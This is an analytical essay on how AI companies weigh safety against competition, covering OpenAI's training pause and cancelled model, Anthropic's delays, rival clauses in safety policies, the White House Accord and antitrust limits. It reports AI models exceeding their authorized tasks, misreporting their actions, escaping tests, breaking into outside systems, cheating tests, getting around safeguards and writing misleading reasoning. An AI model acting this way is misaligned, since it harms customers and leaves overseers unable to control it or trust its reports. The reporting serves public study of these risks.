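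OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company also expected to pause again as new problems emerged. That same week, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could not expect the government to slow its rivals.

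### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). It planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). The tests measured whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

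OpenAI gave up only part of the model's revenue, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was a few weeks old. Customers waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade. Rivals kept releasing models, with Google releasing Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders in October and Anthropic releasing Fable 5.2 in November.

A company that cared only about its own interests might well have shelved GPT-6.1 too. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did could delete a customer's files or spend a customer's money, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face. Shelving GPT-6.1 is therefore weaker evidence of concern for outsiders than delaying Astra, whose skill at hacking made it more useful to some customers.

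### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy to run it). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

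Anthropic took three other steps:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as making safety and security keep up with the pace of development.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
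- It is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, according to Roger Dearnaley, who commented on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

The release pause cost Anthropic little at first, because it had just launched Fable 5.2 and could keep selling it. The cost begins when the next model would have been ready.

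The training delay may eventually cost more. Mowshowitz's earlier estimate of Anthropic's spending commitments implies revenue of about $67 billion a year, or $7.7 billion in six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by 20%, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion in sales. Anthropic can afford that from its roughly $250 billion in cash. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and investors had supplied much of this money by then.

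The same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. By early December it was too soon to tell whether any rival would slow down in response to Anthropic's delay.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months. By this reasoning, a company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks.

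The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up research on the next generation. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can test new ideas and improve existing models, then use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. In a simplified calculation, if the next model would make research 6% faster, getting it six weeks late would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about 2.5 days.

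Lifland expects more from waiting periods, provided that they last throughout takeoff, when AI increasingly automates AI research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
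| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model. All these figures are very uncertain. The last two rows assume the wait begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, and Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Amodei proposes a wait of that length for legislation, while Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version.

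Amodei is describing how the delay affects Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland is describing how it affects the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. If both are right, the delay sets Anthropic back a lot and gains the public very little time. But Lifland's reasoning also casts doubt on the size of Anthropic's setback. If research continues during the delay, Anthropic's technical lead should also shrink by only days, even though its next product will be six weeks late.

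Counting days also leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which is to make the model safer. In the earlier example, a 1 in 100 yearly chance of $5 trillion in damage meant an expected harm of $50 billion a year. Postponing that risk by 2.5 days would be worth about $340 million, much less than the $1.5 billion in lost sales. But if six weeks of security and alignment work also cut the following year's risk by 3%, that would be worth another $1.5 billion, and the delay would be worthwhile. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, removing a whole year's risk would save only $500 million, less than the lost sales.

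Outsiders can't yet see what Anthropic is accomplishing in those weeks. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that if the company were pretending, someone inside would probably expose it.

OpenAI's 11-day pause may have slowed research more than Anthropic's six-week delay will. The pause stopped reinforcement learning and took the best models away from OpenAI's own staff, while Anthropic's researchers can still use theirs.

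### Models that stay inside the company

Customers can't misuse a model that its developer withholds from them. But the model may still escape from a test, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in, or a thief may copy its weights. Employees can also use it to build a more capable successor. Because the developer keeps this research benefit, it gives up less by withholding a model than by delaying its training, but it also removes less of the danger.

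In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control.

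Mills gives two reasons for this. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting around safeguards. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of this reasoning, and some have written misleading reasoning.

Some employees told Mills that the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell products built with them, for example in science and mathematics. That would preserve some of the revenue. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise treats internal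 deployment as a separate stage that needs its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

The 14-day wait is the only one of Anthropic's November measures that directly restricts how the company uses a finished model internally. It covers only capabilities research, so staff could still use the model for other work during that time.

Keeping models internal also makes it harder for competitors to trust one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer firms can develop a model without rivals seeing it, the harder it is for them to sustain pacing. Outside evaluators could help. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who are based inside the company and have roughly the same access as employees.

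### Whether rivals copy restraint

Amodei argues that a careful developer can also reduce the risk from other companies, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its good practices also attract staff and sometimes customers, which gives rivals a commercial reason to match them. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

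If rivals copy a restriction, leakage can be negative, and total harm falls by more than the developer could achieve alone. But the evidence from recruitment is Amodei's own account, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't care much about, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance.

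Some inexpensive practices have spread. OpenAI and Google adopted gated access for their strongest cyber models within about seven months of Anthropic doing so. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and reported similar cases. The spread of outside evaluators is harder to credit to the Race to the Top, because the White House Accord of September 2026 also recommended such steps to the whole industry.

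Other developers have been less likely to follow suit when a company delays a model. Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back Claude. OpenAI did pause in August and September 2026, but in response to the behavior and abilities of its own models. Companies seem readier to copy a practice that has little downside for them than one that could lose them the lead, though there are too few cases to be confident.

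Amodei concedes a tension in his strategy, since a leading company can do more to improve others' practices, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example therefore pushes rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, so the world would remain in danger even if every company matched them. Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the argument for staying in front.

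Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

A rival that delayed a profitable model without any incident of its own would be better evidence for the Race to the Top. Anthropic's six-week delay comes close, because it followed OpenAI's pauses and no incident prompted it. Dearnaley suggests that OpenAI's slowdown was one reason Anthropic felt able to do the same. If so, OpenAI helped set the example, though largely because incidents with its own models had forced it to pause.

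## Safety promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to have in place before using or releasing a model with those capabilities. Some let a company relax a safeguard because a competitor lacks it. Companies revise the policies often, so successive versions show how their promises changed as competition grew.

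### Who has a rival clause

A rival clause is a provision in a company's safety policy that lets it relax a safeguard when competitors lack one. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them measured risk partly against competitors' models. The paper is an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London.

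| Company | How rivals affected its safeguards in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could lower them if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It could adjust them if a rival developed or released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It could lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
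| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It counted only the help a model gave beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It counted only the help a model gave beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It had to confirm rigorously that the rival lacked comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back that up. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

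Meta's safety promise could weaken without anyone deciding to relax it. If a rival released a model that could help cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model would no longer be essential to causing it and would fall below the critical threshold.

Williams and colleagues do not object to measuring the extra risk that a model adds to an existing level, which is common in other industries, but they are concerned about using a competitor's conduct as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

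### The case for matching a careless rival

The companies' defense is a form of the leakage argument. The earlier safeguard cost $300 million a year and removed $500 million of expected harm. If that harm came from misuse, and 90% of it would move to an equally dangerous rival, the safeguard would prevent only $50 million of harm. The company would then spend $6 to prevent each $1 of harm, and could probably do more good by spending the money on something else.

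To use this argument honestly, a company has to know that its rival's model is dangerous and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Both are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival may look more careless than it is. A company under competitive pressure also has a reason to conclude that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly safeguarded.

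The company must also be right that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Attackers may not know which model will help them, or may struggle to switch, particularly from a commercial service to an open model they must run themselves. They may also do more damage with two models than with either alone. If leakage were 90%, dropping the safeguard would still add $50 million of expected harm.

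The argument for making safety promises depend on rivals is weakest for accidents and loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm that a developer prevents by controlling its own model. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more people get such advice when a second company drops its safeguards. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5%.

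A company that used its rival clause might also increase its legal liability. Having adopted a safeguard against a danger, it would struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the company's position to a case in which a worker develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines. Each mine's operator could argue that the other mines would have made the worker ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

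### How small exceptions add up

Rival clauses can weaken safety standards across the industry even if every company applies its own carefully. This can happen suddenly if one developer abandons a safeguard, because the others may drop theirs to avoid a disadvantage. The least responsible company would then set the standard for everyone.

The other is gradual. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10% more risk than its rival's latest model. If the first model carries 10 units of risk, the second may carry 11 and the third 12.1. After six more releases, the limit would be 21.4 units, more than twice the original risk, although neither company had exceeded its rival by more than 10%. If both had kept measuring against the first model, the limit would have stayed at 11.

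OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's would slow this process but might not stop it, because a more capable model can be more dangerous even with better safeguards.

### What changed from one version to the next

Anthropic's policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table tracks what the three companies promised about rivals, drawing on the analysis by Williams and colleagues and on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

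| Version | What it said about rivals | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | A reckless rival might be about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones | The added risk would be small |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would no longer commit to pausing whatever rivals did | Competition, named openly |
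| OpenAI, 2023 | Nothing | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It might adjust safeguards, under the conditions above | A careless rival would limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Nothing | |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopting its safeguards might depend on whether others did | Some safeguards do little for society unless everyone adopts them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It removed that sentence but could still lower security to match public models | The same |

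All three companies made their safeguards more dependent on rivals between 2023 and early 2025. Google DeepMind slightly reversed this change in September 2025 by removing a sentence from its policy. Williams and colleagues suspect that fear of losing business contributed to the shift toward dependence on rivals, though none of the six policies they analyzed gave it as a reason.

Most of Anthropic's other revisions had stated reasons unrelated to competition, and they tightened some rules while loosening others. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, but it also extended the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent tests had crowded out better ones. In May 2025 it changed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied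 that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The timing looks convenient, but Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to have an employee steal it.

In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July the company replaced its promise to show the complete reports to all regular staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees.

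### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's early policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if its safety work fell behind. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

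Anthropic's policy now describes the problem much as the race models do. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise in anticipation, before the promise had forced it to fall behind a reckless rival.

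The change did not remove any safeguards already in use, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But some future safeguards, including a demanding security standard from the research organization RAND, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still makes some promises about future models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or sharply accelerate AI progress.

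| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary |
| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | No delay |

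Anthropic makes a separate promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor has a much better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Competitors can therefore lead Anthropic to raise its standards as well as lower them.

Anthropic's policy makes no promise for the situation in which a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners. Its promise for a clear lead may also rarely apply, since Amodei says the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, and the company's six-week training delay in November showed that it would sometimes do so. But outsiders cannot rely on these pauses, because the policy does not require them.

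If the argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report supporting that decision. The trustees could then refuse approval without first replacing any directors. However, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

Critics think Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant acknowledged that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Another recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

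That conclusion is too strong, because the companies have kept many safeguards that lost them customers. A promise matters more when it is expensive to keep than when it is convenient. Anthropic withdrew this one before finding out whether it would keep it at high expense.

Anthropic gave investors a similar message in its October 2026 filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not otherwise slow its development unilaterally. In the filing, Anthropic also describes self-improving AI as central to its business and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to build it. The November delay was therefore more than investors had reason to expect, though it was short.

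### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and senior executives of five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

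1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including any unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives reports from the other three layers.

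This covers training and internal use, which prices and customer vetting do not reach. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

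The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. A developer can pass every audit and still gain by moving faster than its rivals. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a completed achievement (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

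Without consequences for failing them, the outside audits may achieve as little as Responsible Care's did in the chemical industry. By contrast, insurers and a government regulator backed INPO's inspections of nuclear plants.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

If each developer is waiting for the others to act, they could agree to act together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint measures such as testing one another's models, reporting near-misses, sharing computing power for safety work, and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. The first three carry some legal risk in the United States, and a joint pause probably carries the most.

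Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Each of the ways a developer might restrain itself becomes more suspect when rivals adopt it together:

| Joint measure | How antitrust law might see it |
|---|---|
| Adding the same surcharge for risk | Price fixing |
| Pausing training or delaying releases | Restricting output |
| Deciding which company may serve which customers | Dividing up the market |
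| Revealing unreleased capabilities or release dates | Sharing competitively sensitive information |

A shared surcharge shows why agreements between rivals are legally suspect. In the earlier example, the right charge ranged from $1 to $7.91 per million tokens, depending on the largest disaster the developer counted. Companies that wanted to overcharge together could defend almost any surcharge in that range as a charge for risk.

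Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

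Companies may still act alike without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm slows down as long as it sees the other doing so, and antitrust law generally allows this if each decides independently. But public statements that invite rivals to slow down can look like the start of an agreement. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the Musk company that includes xAI) on September 18, 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

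Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of that work, since companies can test their own models and publish the results without an agreement between them, but a waiver matters more for a joint pause.

Felstead argues that even a baseless fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law allows. Until that year, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines recognizing that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit.

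Felstead proposes new guidance and laws modeled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. One of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits what plaintiffs can win from registered research ventures to their actual losses, instead of three times as much. Guidance alone would offer less protection, because customers can still sue even if the Justice Department says in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan.

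A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for such a law. Mowshowitz summarizes them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei would let states set stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Weil's strict liability would go further by making companies pay for harm they cause even when they take reasonable care.

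OpenAI published its proposed limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay. OpenAI and Anthropic both want the whole industry to accept more restraint than either has promised to exercise alone.

### Whether common rules would protect incumbents

The companies asking for common rules already lead the market, so critics suspect they want to keep newcomers out. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

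Compliance costs give this charge some support. Suppose audits and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year. A company with $32.6 billion in revenue would spend about 0.15% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Rules that apply only above a high level of capability would exempt most start-ups, since training a frontier model already costs far more than they can afford. But exempting a small company that did reach that level would leave the danger in place.

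A common slowdown could also protect incumbents by letting them earn money from their current models for longer. How much it protected them would depend on the rule. If every company could improve its models by only a fixed amount each year, the leaders would keep their lead. A cap on capability that rose over time would let other companies catch up, because they could keep improving until they reached the cap. A leading developer that supported such a cap would be risking its own position, which would make its concern for safety easier to believe.
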